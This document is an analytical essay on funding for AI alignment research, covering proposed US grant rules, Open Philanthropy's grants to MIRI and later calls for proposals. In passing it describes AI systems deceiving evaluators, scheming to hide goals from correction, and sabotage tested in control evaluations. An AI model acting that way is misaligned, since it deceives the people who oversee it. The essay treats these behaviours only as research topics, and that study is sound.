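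The clause that could matter most to small groups would abolish fixed-amount awards unless a statute allows them. Under such an award, the agency pays an agreed sum for agreed work instead of checking what each part cost. A university can also pass money to a small partner through a fixed-amount subaward. The Office of Management and Budget argues in the proposal, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), that these awards limit transparency and that agencies have used them inconsistently.

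That is a fair concern, since a recipient who does the work for less than the award can keep the difference. But the arrangement suits organisations with little accounting capacity. If it cut the weekly administration in the budget from six hours to three, it would save 450 hours, or $33,750. Abolishing the arrangement would remove that saving for future awards.

Payment rules would become stricter too. Once agencies have systems to collect the information, grantees would have to explain in each request the purpose of the payment and the work it supports. Agencies would also have to check the recipient against Do Not Pay, a Treasury database for catching improper payments, before every payment. If each explanation took two hours, 36 monthly requests would add 72 hours, or $5,400. The group could cut this to $1,800 by billing every three months, but with a one-month wait for payment it would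 need $88,889 in cash, double the amount needed with monthly billing. Any extra month of delay caused by the checks would tie up another $22,222.

An agency could also suspend an award for up to 90 days. The group would then have to find other work for the project's staff, lay them off or cover their pay from its reserves. The project normally spends about $67,000 in three months.

The audit clauses would barely change the group's budget. OMB's summary of its changes lists no new audit threshold, so the group would remain exempt. Agencies and inspectors could order additional audits only where a statute authorises them; at present a regulation is enough. Agencies already have to pay for additional audits that they arrange, so the group would save staff time rather than fees. Officials could still review compliance. OMB is separately studying the single audit process with the health department's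 inspector general, which may matter more in the long run.

Under several smaller clauses, a research group would have to use E-Verify, the government's system for checking that people may work in the United States, for staff on the award. Conference costs would need the agency's express approval in the terms of the award, and publication costs would need advance approval unless a statute required them. This could be expensive in machine learning, where researchers present much of their work at conferences. If the group had budgeted $8,000 a year for travel and fees and the agency refused approval, donors would have to cover $24,000 over three years.

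The group would also have to disclose whether anyone working on the proposal or the award had worked for the agency in the previous two years. Investigators could use such disclosures in False Claims Act cases, according to Wiley Rein's alert.

Some changes would reduce work. OMB encourages agencies to ask for short statements of interest when they expect many applications or long proposals. Suppose a group replaced five full applications with five short statements of 20 hours each, and the agency invited two full proposals. The group would spend 340 hours per award won instead of 600, saving $19,500. OMB would also stop pointing recipients to two elaborate frameworks for financial controls and give them more room to design their own controls, which should suit an organisation with one bookkeeper.

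According to Wiley Rein's alert, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) left the system for setting overhead rates unchanged because Congress had intervened, but may return to it later. OMB expects the whole proposal to impose only "modest administrative costs". Even if that is true on average, it could understate the effect on small recipients, because a payment request takes the same time whether it is for $20,000 or $2 million.

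### The same project with foundation money

At Open Philanthropy in 2017, the program officer did much of the writing that applicants do at NSF. If the group spent 60 hours on conversations, a budget and short annual reports, administering the grant would cost $4,500 over three years, compared with $82,500 for the federal grant. If it were paid at the start of each year, the group would also not need to lend money to the project.

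The 60 hours are an assumption, and some foundations ask for far more. The group would have to keep proper accounts and file tax returns regardless of who funds it. How much overhead a foundation covers depends on its policy, and one that pays none could leave more overhead unfunded than NSF does.

A team without its own legal organisation can use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the grant, employs the staff or pays the bills, and takes a fee. At 10 percent, the fee on $800,000 would be $80,000, nearly as much as the cost of administering the federal grant in the example. But the fee would cover the team's payroll, accounts and a legal entity to operate under, not just the paperwork for one award.

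Fiscal sponsorship works less well with federal money. The sponsor becomes the legal recipient and takes on the liability, so many sponsors charge more for government grants or refuse them. The audit threshold applies to the sponsor's total federal spending. A sponsor already spending $900,000 a year in federal money would pass $1 million with this award, even though the award alone is far too small to trigger an audit. A sponsor that already has a single audit every year can more easily take another grant.

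### A filter on organisations or on ideas?

Most of these costs depend on who does the research. A mathematician working on theories of agency at a large university can hand the forms to a grants office, while an eight-person group running conventional chatbot tests has to fill them in itself. If anything, theory is cheaper to administer, because its budget is mostly salaries, with few large purchases.

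Compliance could still change the mix of ideas that reach reviewers if speculative work is concentrated in small groups. In a hypothetical pool of 100 possible proposals, 60 are legible and 40 are speculative. Small groups would write 10 of the legible proposals and 24 of the speculative ones, and universities would write the rest. If the paperwork deterred half the small groups' proposals in each category, 55 legible and 28 speculative proposals would remain. The speculative share of proposals reaching reviewers would fall from 40 percent to about 34 percent.

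A flat-rate award, payment in advance or a shared grants office might bring those proposals back, but more tolerant reviewers would not. An investigator could separate the effect of reviewers' caution from that of compliance costs by comparing speculative proposals from universities with similar ones from small groups, and by asking groups that never applied why they didn't. The budget shows that a small group could have good financial reasons to avoid federal money, but not how many AI safety groups have avoided it, or whether they were more worried about paperwork, political interference or rejection.

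OMB proposes that payment requests tie federal money to "measurable award activities and outcomes". Like the benchmarks in the 2025 executive order, this requirement would be harder for a theorist to meet than for a team testing chatbots, even if the theorist worked at a university.

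## Hits-based giving and Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

A funder that wants measurable results every year will rarely back long shots, because most of them never produce any. Karnofsky (2016) argued in *Hits-based giving* that a philanthropy should be willing to fund projects that are more than 90 percent likely to fail. Open Philanthropy soon had to apply this approach to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the best-known group doing speculative alignment theory. It commissioned technical reviews of MIRI's work in 2016. The reviews were mostly doubtful, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. By 2020 its grants to MIRI totaled nearly $15 million.

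### The case for funding probable failures

Karnofsky starts from the principle that a funder should do as much good as it can on average. This principle alone gives the funder no reason to prefer either risky or safe grants, so he needs further premises to show that long shots are often the better choice.

He argues that a few successes probably account for most of what philanthropy achieves. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill that other funders neglected. One such success could make up for a long list of a donor's failures, as it can for a venture capitalist.

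Karnofsky also thinks philanthropists are better placed than others to take these risks. Governments have more money but must justify their spending to a wide public, and investors need a profit.

Karnofsky's last premise is that the best opportunities often look unpromising. An idea with strong evidence, expert support and obvious appeal has probably found a funder already. If Open Philanthropy insisted on these qualities, it would rule out the projects most likely to become hits. He concludes that it should not require strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every grant convincingly in writing.

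He would still take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with a grant. He wants staff to consider how much harm a misguided project could do, and to know a field deeply before funding work in it, since other funders may have had good reasons to reject an exciting idea.

The historical premise is the hardest to check, because failed grants are harder to find than famous successes. At a public event in June 2017, Karnofsky acknowledged that he did not know whether hits-based giving did more good than funding proven programmes, according to a transcript from GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy had just separated. He thought nobody could calculate the return because too many failures were hard to find, but he considered the known hits reason enough to try the approach.

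Most ideas that experts reject are bad, so a funder that stops relying on expert consensus needs another way to find the few good ones. Karnofsky proposes relying on well-informed people whom the funder trusts.

### Three ways to delegate

In his 2017 essay on choosing grants, Karnofsky describes three ways for a donor to handle more proposals than one person can understand. His example is a grant for research on new malaria treatments.

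- **Project-based:** a program officer finds a promising project and presents it to the donor, who decides whether it is likely to work.
- **People-based:** the donor chooses an officer to trust and accepts that person's recommendation without knowing the details of the research.
- **Process-based:** the donor sets criteria, several reviewers rate each proposal, and a fixed rule turns their ratings into a decision.

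Project-based delegation wastes the officer's knowledge. The donor usually knows less about the field than the officer, works on it only part-time and cannot quickly measure whether a grant is going well. Officers therefore tend to recommend grants that are easy to defend, as Karnofsky warned.

This can happen even if nobody fears failure. In the earlier example, the long shot A had an expected value of 2.5 units and the safer grant B 1.8. Suppose an officer has time to write up only one of them, and expects the donor to approve A 40 percent of the time and B 90 percent of the time. Recommending A is then worth 1 unit on average and recommending B about 1.6, so an officer who cares only about doing good should recommend B.

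Open Philanthropy tried to reduce this pressure by having other staff write the public explanation of a grant after the decision-makers approved the basic case. The officer still had to persuade Karnofsky and Tuna, so the last 10 percent in their 50/40/10 rule mattered.

A funder of neglected causes who delegates grant decisions to the most impressive people will tend to choose those who have already succeeded in popular fields. Karnofsky's ideal was to find people who would make the decisions he and Tuna would make with more expertise and time. Choosing such people protects the donor's unusual priorities, but they are likely to share the donor's blind spots.

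### What the reviewers made of MIRI's research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. In its main programme, Agent Foundations, it looked for mathematical descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making that might apply to very advanced AI. In 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year.

Open Philanthropy found this work unusually hard to judge and reviewed it much more heavily than Karnofsky's people-based ideal would suggest. MIRI submitted five recent results. Four AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up detailed reviews of four of the results, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100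 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers liked one paper much more than the rest. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built software that lets a logical system reason about its own proofs, to a chosen depth. A program could use this to check that a new version of itself was safe before installing it, and that version could check the next. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) called the results an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Both internal reviewers whose comments appear there doubted that real AI systems would face the problem, because they expected such systems to reason more by rules of thumb than by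 formal proof.

A second paper, on "inductive coherence", was about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet worked out. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, so a sensible reasoner should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, and the ten probabilities should add up to 1. MIRI's algorithm produces estimates that converge as it runs longer. One outside reviewer objected that its running time grows double-exponentially. An algorithm that needs 2^(2ⁿ) steps at stage n, for example, takes about 4 billion steps at stage 5 and about 18 billion billion at stage 6. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could tell how far an early estimate was from the final one.

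The other published paper dealt with forecasting questions whose answers take longer and longer to arrive. If the answer to question *n* takes *e*ⁿ steps to arrive, a forecaster has seen only 13 answers after a million steps, so it cannot reliably learn which of its advisers to follow. MIRI proved that a forecaster could still reach a weaker goal under strong assumptions. One outside reviewer found errors in the proof that were probably fixable, and thought a postdoc could reproduce the main results in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

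Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers overall considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Its staff compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, which strengthens that objection.

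### MIRI's reply

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, accepted several of the criticisms. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), he agreed that neither of the two weaker papers was very compelling alone. MIRI found them interesting because one described how to respect logical relations between statements, the other described how to learn from patterns, and the simple ways of doing these two things were incompatible. Attempts to combine the two approaches led to a more general theory called logical induction.

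He rejected the complaint about speed, arguing that even an extremely slow algorithm was progress because existing theories of ideal reasoning describe calculations that no computer could ever finish. He traced most of the disagreement to two other questions, neither of which a reviewer has to answer to check a proof: how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first.

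MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their verdicts should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that MIRI has made real progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 90 percent of the time if it had and 95 percent of the time if it had not. A bad review should lower the funder's estimate only to 19 percent. If reviewers would be unimpressed by real progress only 30 percent of the time, the same review should lower the estimate to 7 percent.

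A group whose project had failed could make the same prediction, so MIRI's foresight is weak evidence that its work was good. But it does show that merit review in a pre-paradigmatic field requires a funder to judge the reviewers as well as the research. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect deeper understanding, but it might also reflect longer familiarity with MIRI's way of thinking.

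### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave about $500,000 for one year, mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all closely fit Karnofsky's doctrine of hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, thought the work would be very valuable if that assessment was wrong, and thought traditional funders were less likely to support MIRI than to support most other groups. It also wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field.

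Other reasons for the grant had little to do with long shots. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for explaining the alignment problem early, in writing dating back to 2001. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy also favoured MIRI for sharing the values of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The grant is therefore an imperfect test of hits-based giving, since a cautious funder might also have paid for past work and staff time.

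Open Philanthropy had no voters or auditors to satisfy, but concern about what a grant would seem to endorse also affected the amount. It thought it could justify any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that would best signal its attitude. It worried that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment.

In this case Open Philanthropy also made more of the scientific judgment public than NSF usually does, since NSF sends reviews to applicants but does not publish them. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers, along with the internal reviews whose writers agreed, and let MIRI reply. The experts influenced how much MIRI got, but three staff members (Dewey, Karnofsky and the lead investigator, Nick Beckstead) decided that the experts' doubts did not justify refusing MIRI altogether.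 An agency that funded proposals strictly in order of score would probably have given MIRI nothing.

### From one enthusiast to a committee

The reduced funding lasted little more than a year. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, not far below the level it had rejected in 2016.

| Year | Amount | Period | Purpose and basis |
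|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | General support, after the technical reviews |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | General support, largely because of one very positive review |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Not stated | Stipends and guidance for people moving into AI safety |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | General support, with the amount set by a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | General support, with the amount set by the same committee |

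Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons for the increase. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look like less of an endorsement. It was still sceptical, given its advisers' opinions taken together, but it now saw a much better case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

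Logical induction was one of the five results in the 2016 review, but MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality, so the outside experts did not see it, though they reviewed two of the papers that led up to it. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after a presentation. If Open Philanthropy had relied only on the outside reviews, it would have missed the result that later changed its mind.

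The 2017 decision worked rather like a "golden ticket" system, in which one reviewer's enthusiasm can outweigh several others' doubts. Such a system can get a good idea funded despite those doubts, but a funder that consults enough reviewers will eventually find one who admires a bad idea. If ten reviewers each independently had a 5 percent chance of admiring worthless work, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them would admire it. The qualifications of Open Philanthropy's reviewer make such an error less likely, but readers cannot check the reviewer's argument because Open Philanthropy did not publish the review with the grant.

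A committee set the size of the next two general grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read and discussed material from several organisations. Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. It acknowledged that it had struggled to judge the right size for these grants and was not providing as much oversight as it wanted.

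A grantee that divides a committee is more likely to get money if the committee averages the amounts its members propose than if it averages their scores and applies a cut-off. Suppose five members would give an organisation $0, $0, $1 million, $2 million and $7 million. The average is $2 million, although three of the five wanted to give less than that. At NIH, an application with a poor average score usually gets no money.

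Open Philanthropy made the committee's first grant to MIRI in February 2019 and increased it that November. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) states that Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, and the announcement of the $7.7 million grant in 2020 repeats this. Neither announcement reports a new technical review, although in 2016 Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. It had also said that before renewing again it would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit. The committee may have discussed this in private, but outsiders learned much less about the reasons for the 2020 grant than about those for the earlier $500,000 grant.

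According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 award and the money left from the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, about 60 percent of its expected budget. Good Ventures supplied $6.24 million of the award. The rest was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy dropped that partnership and other funders covered his share.

The five grants total $14.76 million, almost exactly the amount MIRI credits to Open Philanthropy in *Top Contributors*. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022, and Good Ventures later stopped supporting MIRI.

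### How would anyone know if it worked?

Critics of hits-based giving can point out that a hit may take decades to appear, so a bad officer could make bad grants for a whole career. Even quick results would not reliably distinguish a good officer from a mediocre one. Suppose a good officer picks a hit 10 percent of the time and a mediocre one 5 percent. After 20 grants each, the good officer has a 39 percent chance of having fewer than two hits, and the mediocre one has a 26 percent chance of having two or more.

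Karnofsky replied in 2017 that officers had to include predictions with probabilities in the internal case for each grant. Staff would later check whether things they called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. For AI safety, he suggested counting the people who worked on the problem and asking trusted advisers how good those people were. Such checks can expose careless or overconfident officers. They are less useful for the central question about MIRI, since an officer could correctly predict how many papers it would publish and still be wrong about whether they mattered. Karnofsky also acknowledged at the time that Open Philanthropy had not yet evaluated much of its past impact.

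Some hits arrive sooner. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the doctrine, cites the funder's support, starting in 2017, for David Baker's work on protein design, which helped earn him a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also lists campaigns for more housing and for cage-free eggs. None of the three concerns AI alignment, and Baker was already a leader in his field. Credit for the cage-free victories is also hard to assign. In 2017 Karnofsky thought some of the early ones had been inevitable or already on the way before Open Philanthropy's money arrived.

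### Can "high risk" excuse bad judgement?

A funder that expects nine in ten of its grants to fail can describe almost any failure as part of the plan. Karnofsky answered that a serious hits-based funder, unlike an arrogant one, states its doubts, studies the case against a project and observes ordinary ethics. Open Philanthropy met the first two conditions unusually well in its 2016 report on MIRI. But careful work before a grant cannot show that the chance of success was as high as the grant officer believed.

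As the example of grants A and B showed, slightly overestimating a long shot's chance of success can make it the wrong choice. Coefficient Giving now suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases.

Open Philanthropy has also become more demanding about what it funds. It still does not require strong evidence or consensus, but it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", and will not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. This makes it harder to excuse poor judgement as risk-taking, but it could also exclude some speculative alignment theory. Mathematicians could check MIRI's papers, but in 2016 neither the reviewers nor Open Philanthropy could say with confidence what result would show that the programme was succeeding.

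### Favouring friends

A funder that relies on trust may end up supporting its friends. Karnofsky acknowledged this risk in 2016. Program officers were often friends with the people best suited to advise them or receive grants, and he shared a house with people who had similar interests. He thought that excluding everyone with such ties would sacrifice too much, because the few best projects might be among those lost. Instead, staff would disclose their connections, look for opposing views and consult colleagues who had none.

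Open Philanthropy took some of these precautions with MIRI. It chose recent papers partly to avoid reviewing work Christiano had helped write, and it got opinions from academics outside its own circle. But the later committee, which described itself as "a small set of close-in people", set the amount of the largest grant.

The advantage given to applicants who share the funder's values is harder to fix with disclosure. Open Philanthropy openly counted MIRI's commitment to effective altruism in MIRI's favour, which may have been sensible because it planned to attach few conditions to the money. A theorist with equally good ideas but no connection to the movement would have lacked that advantage, and might never have met anyone at Open Philanthropy who could recommend a grant.

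## The move of philanthropic alignment funding towards empirical machine learning

When a foundation issues an open call for proposals, researchers who know nobody on its staff can apply, but its choice of topics still determines who has much chance of being funded. Open Philanthropy issued two broad calls for technical alignment research, in 2021 and 2025, and both favoured empirical machine learning, meaning experiments on trained AI systems. Critics think this has deprived alignment theory of money and talent. In 2026, however, the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, made its largest AI safety grant to an organisation that works on both theory and experiments.

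### The 2021 call for work on deep learning

In August 2021 Open Philanthropy posted a draft call on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and invited comments. It was willing to change the structure but unlikely to add or remove research directions. In the final version, Open Philanthropy asked for projects on deep learning systems in four directions:

- **Measuring and forecasting risks:** finding out how often systems show dangerous behaviour, and how this changes as they improve.
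- **Enhancing human feedback:** giving a system good training signals on tasks that people find hard or slow to judge.
- **Interpretability:** working out how a neural network computes its outputs.
- **Truthful and honest AI:** building systems that avoid falsehoods and accurately report what they believe.

The background section, by Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, focused on a future in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks. Human evaluators who reward such a system for good behaviour may be unable to judge very complex work, or the system may learn to deceive them. It may also behave well throughout training and then pursue a different goal in the real world. Applicants had to explain how their project would help prevent such failures.

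Open Philanthropy did not make theory a research direction of its own, though applicants could propose theoretical work, such as new definitions of honesty, if it would be useful in machine learning research. A mathematician studying idealised agents, as MIRI did, had no obvious place to apply. Because its choice of topics had already excluded such proposals, Open Philanthropy never had to decide whether they were too risky.

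The grants followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports grants totalling $14,459,002, almost as much as the funder had given MIRI in five grants between 2016 and 2020. The money went to 24 recipients, 20 of them affiliated with a university or research institute. Seven worked on human feedback, seven on truthful AI and only two on measuring and forecasting risks.

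Open Philanthropy later raised the total to $16,604,737, according to the May 2025 update of Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). That version also names 24 recipients, but all of them have an institution, and it no longer includes the four people without one. Those four may have received money from another source, so their absence does not mean that they lost their grants.

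Many of the recipients were professors at universities such as Stanford, Princeton and Columbia, who could also have applied to NSF. Although the philanthropy was free to back unusual people, it mostly chose researchers whom a government panel would have recognised. It may have done so because it wanted deep learning experts, and most of those willing to apply for a grant work at universities.

### The 2025 call

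Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was much larger. It covered 21 research areas, and Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if enough good applications arrived.

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $14.5 million awarded in April 2022, later revised to $16.6 million | About $40 million planned |
| Size of a grant | Normally up to $1 million over two years | Typically $50,000 to $5 million |
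| First step | Project description of 2–5 pages, with a budget | Expression of interest of 300 words |
| Assessment | Two stages, with follow-up questions or an interview for some | Fuller proposal and a short video call for small grants, more discussion for large ones |
| Decision | Late March, after a January deadline | Within about two months of applying |
| Theory | No direction of its own | Two areas, plus two for conceptual work and new approaches |

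In 2025 Open Philanthropy published detailed criteria for each area, some compulsory and some desirable, which brought it closer to merit review than Karnofsky's ideal of trusting people. But it did not promise a panel of outside experts in either call. It chose the areas with its technical advisers and acknowledged a bias towards subjects its evaluators knew. It did not intend the list as a ranking of what mattered most for AI safety.

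Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was especially eager to fund. One was the control evaluation, a contest between two teams. The "blue" team designs safeguards that let an untrusted AI do useful work, such as writing software. The "red" team controls the AI and tries to sabotage the work before the blue team catches it. Control evaluations are among the easiest kinds of alignment research for outsiders to judge, because the results show how often the sabotage succeeded and how much useful work the safeguards allowed.

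Open Philanthropy would set a high bar for three other areas, which it marked with a dagger. It asked applicants with more than one idea to avoid these areas if they could. The three were conceptual research, new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI, and the design of AI systems that are easier to understand. The first two were the natural places for speculative alignment work.

### What a theorist could propose

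*TAIS RFP*, Open Philanthropy's guide to the call's research areas, strongly favors theory that experiments can check.

The starred theoretical area was the estimation of rare misbehaviour. If an AI model does something disastrous in one conversation out of ten million, researchers who test a million random conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A company whose model holds 100 million conversations a day would expect ten such disasters daily. Researchers hope to estimate the probability from patterns of activity inside the network, without first finding an example. Open Philanthropy preferred studies of events just common enough for brute-force sampling to confirm the estimate, so a reviewer can check the answer even though the work needs a good deal of mathematics.

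An unmarked area covered "inductive biases", the tendencies that make a network learn one solution when many would fit its training data. A good theory of these might predict whether training is likely to produce scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals to avoid correction. Open Philanthropy accepted that experiments alone cannot answer some of these questions, because nobody can try every possible input, but it thought researchers should study today's models by experiment wherever possible. It required theorists to show that real networks did not commonly violate their claims, and wanted them to test their ideas on small models first, then on real language models as soon as they could.

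Open Philanthropy marked research on the nature of agency with the dagger it used for conceptual work. It said it "may also be interested" in such research if applicants had a strong record in philosophically difficult subjects. It explained its reluctance by saying that progress had been extremely difficult and detached from real AI systems, that the subject had attracted more people than its tractability justified, and that staff "may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

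Open Philanthropy also wanted applicants proposing entirely new approaches to superintelligence to have a record of progress in a field with little feedback. It offered planning grants of three or six months to help applicants develop an idea. These grants are a sensible way to limit spending on ideas that are unlikely to succeed, but requiring a record would exclude many newcomers, whom NIH panels seem to penalise most for taking risks.

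Elsewhere in the call, Open Philanthropy argued that many current safety techniques would probably fail on AI far more capable than people. It said that techniques that kept working would seem to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory". It still steered applicants away from the most speculative theory.

A funder can prefer empirical work to theory without disliking risk. Suppose one theory proposal in twenty is worth 30 units and the other nineteen are worth nothing, while every empirical proposal is worth 2. A funder who cannot tell the theory proposals apart gets an average of 1.5 units from each and should fund empirical work. If an expert could rule out ten of the nineteen worthless proposals, the remaining ten would be worth 3 units each on average, and theory would become the better choice. If Open Philanthropy was in the first funder's position, it needed better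 evaluators of theory more than it needed a greater tolerance for risk.

### What Coefficient Giving opened in 2026

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have issued a comparable call for technical research in 2026, though one may be coming. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists writing a section of a future call among the possible tasks in its placement description, *Coefficient Giving*. The placement also involves interviewing outside experts and pitching neglected work to potential grantees.

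The calls Coefficient Giving opened in 2026 were for people and organisations. In March, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised funding to the university's scientists for projects that help new talent start working on the risks of advanced AI. In September, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind* to find founders for ambitious safety initiatives. An earlier call, for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, closed in February. According to its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving was winding down the fund behind that call and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

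Its spending nevertheless grew rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (efforts to bring people and organisations into the field). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

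Decisions became faster too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to combine rigorous experiments with "semiautomated" theory, in which AI systems do part of the mathematical work. It argues that the best systems can now make real theoretical progress, and that theorists have more ways to check their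 results than researchers trying to raise a benchmark score.

That argument reverses the usual view of which research is easy to assess. It is convincing for proofs, which a computer can check line by line, but less so for the definitions behind them. Still, when proofs take less work, researchers can discover sooner that a definition produces no useful results.

By choosing Irving's organisation, Coefficient Giving also left most judgements about individual theory projects to people with the expertise it lacked, much as Karnofsky had recommended. A small part of the base grant is for Resolution to pass on to researchers elsewhere. An independent theorist who might have answered an open call now has to start an organisation, join one or persuade an intermediary like Resolution.

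Experimental work also received large sums. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered control evaluations, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and runs benchmarks.

### Other foundations' topics

Other philanthropic calls also concentrate on existing kinds of AI. In *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asked for technical research that helps people understand, predict and control the risks of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. It offered grants of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. Theorists could apply if their ideas had some bearing on those systems.

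The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, had different priorities in its 2026 call. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers money, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. The institute prioritises "AI-first" projects whose members want to work there in person, and it hopes to keep AI research from becoming too centralised. These aims would suit a small team building safety tools better than a mathematician working alone at home.

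The similar topics at several foundations are not independent judgments of theory, because funders in this field read one another's calls. In 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy also referred applicants interested in rare misbehaviour to an earlier Schmidt Sciences call.

### Counting the grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, is the best-known attempt to sort Open Philanthropy's technical grants by topic. Using the public grants database, it counted about $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do or tend to do, received 68 percent of this, or about $19 million, leaving about $9 million for all other technical research.

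The count was useful because the funder had published no such breakdown, but its results depend heavily on how one person classified the grants, many of which fit more than one topic. A study of how often models deceive their users, for example, could count as an evaluation or as alignment research. If the author had put a single $5 million grant in a different category, the share for evaluations would have fallen from 68 to 50 percent. The count also stopped before the end of the year, and a public database may omit recent grants.

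Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024 is $168 million, six times the total in this count. Much of the difference probably comes from security and fieldbuilding, which the count mostly left out, and from grants the funder made or published later. The 68 percent share can't be assumed to hold for the larger total.

Evaluations are also only one kind of empirical research. In 2022, only two of the 24 named recipients worked on measuring and forecasting risks, although some of those working on truthful AI may also have built benchmarks. The high share for evaluations in 2024 therefore suggests a change within experimental work, away from interpretability and training methods. It provides little evidence about theory, which was not a separate research direction in 2022 either.

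Newer sources may allow a better count. Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database. In December 2026, Garg sorted the projects of four training programmes by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Those projects indicate what new researchers are learning, but counting them does not show where the money goes, because one project may cost a hundred times as much as another.

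### The case for more theory

Critics on alignment forums believe Open Philanthropy's grants depended on an unfinished plan. As they understand the plan, developers would first build AI about as capable as a human researcher and use current methods to make it reasonably cooperative. That AI would then work out how to align far more powerful systems.

Critics of this move object that researchers could not rely on an AI system to solve alignment without knowing what to ask it. If they cannot define a safe superintelligent system, they cannot tell a correct solution from a persuasive mistake. Formulating the question would require mathematics and philosophy, which the critics think funders have neglected. In their view, experiments on today's models attract money partly because academics can do them without understanding the deeper problem and grantmakers can easily judge the results.

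The 2025 call offers some support for this. Among its example projects, Open Philanthropy listed the question of when people could verify alignment research done by AI, which is close to the gap the critics describe. But it put the question under conceptual work, one of the areas it encouraged applicants to avoid.

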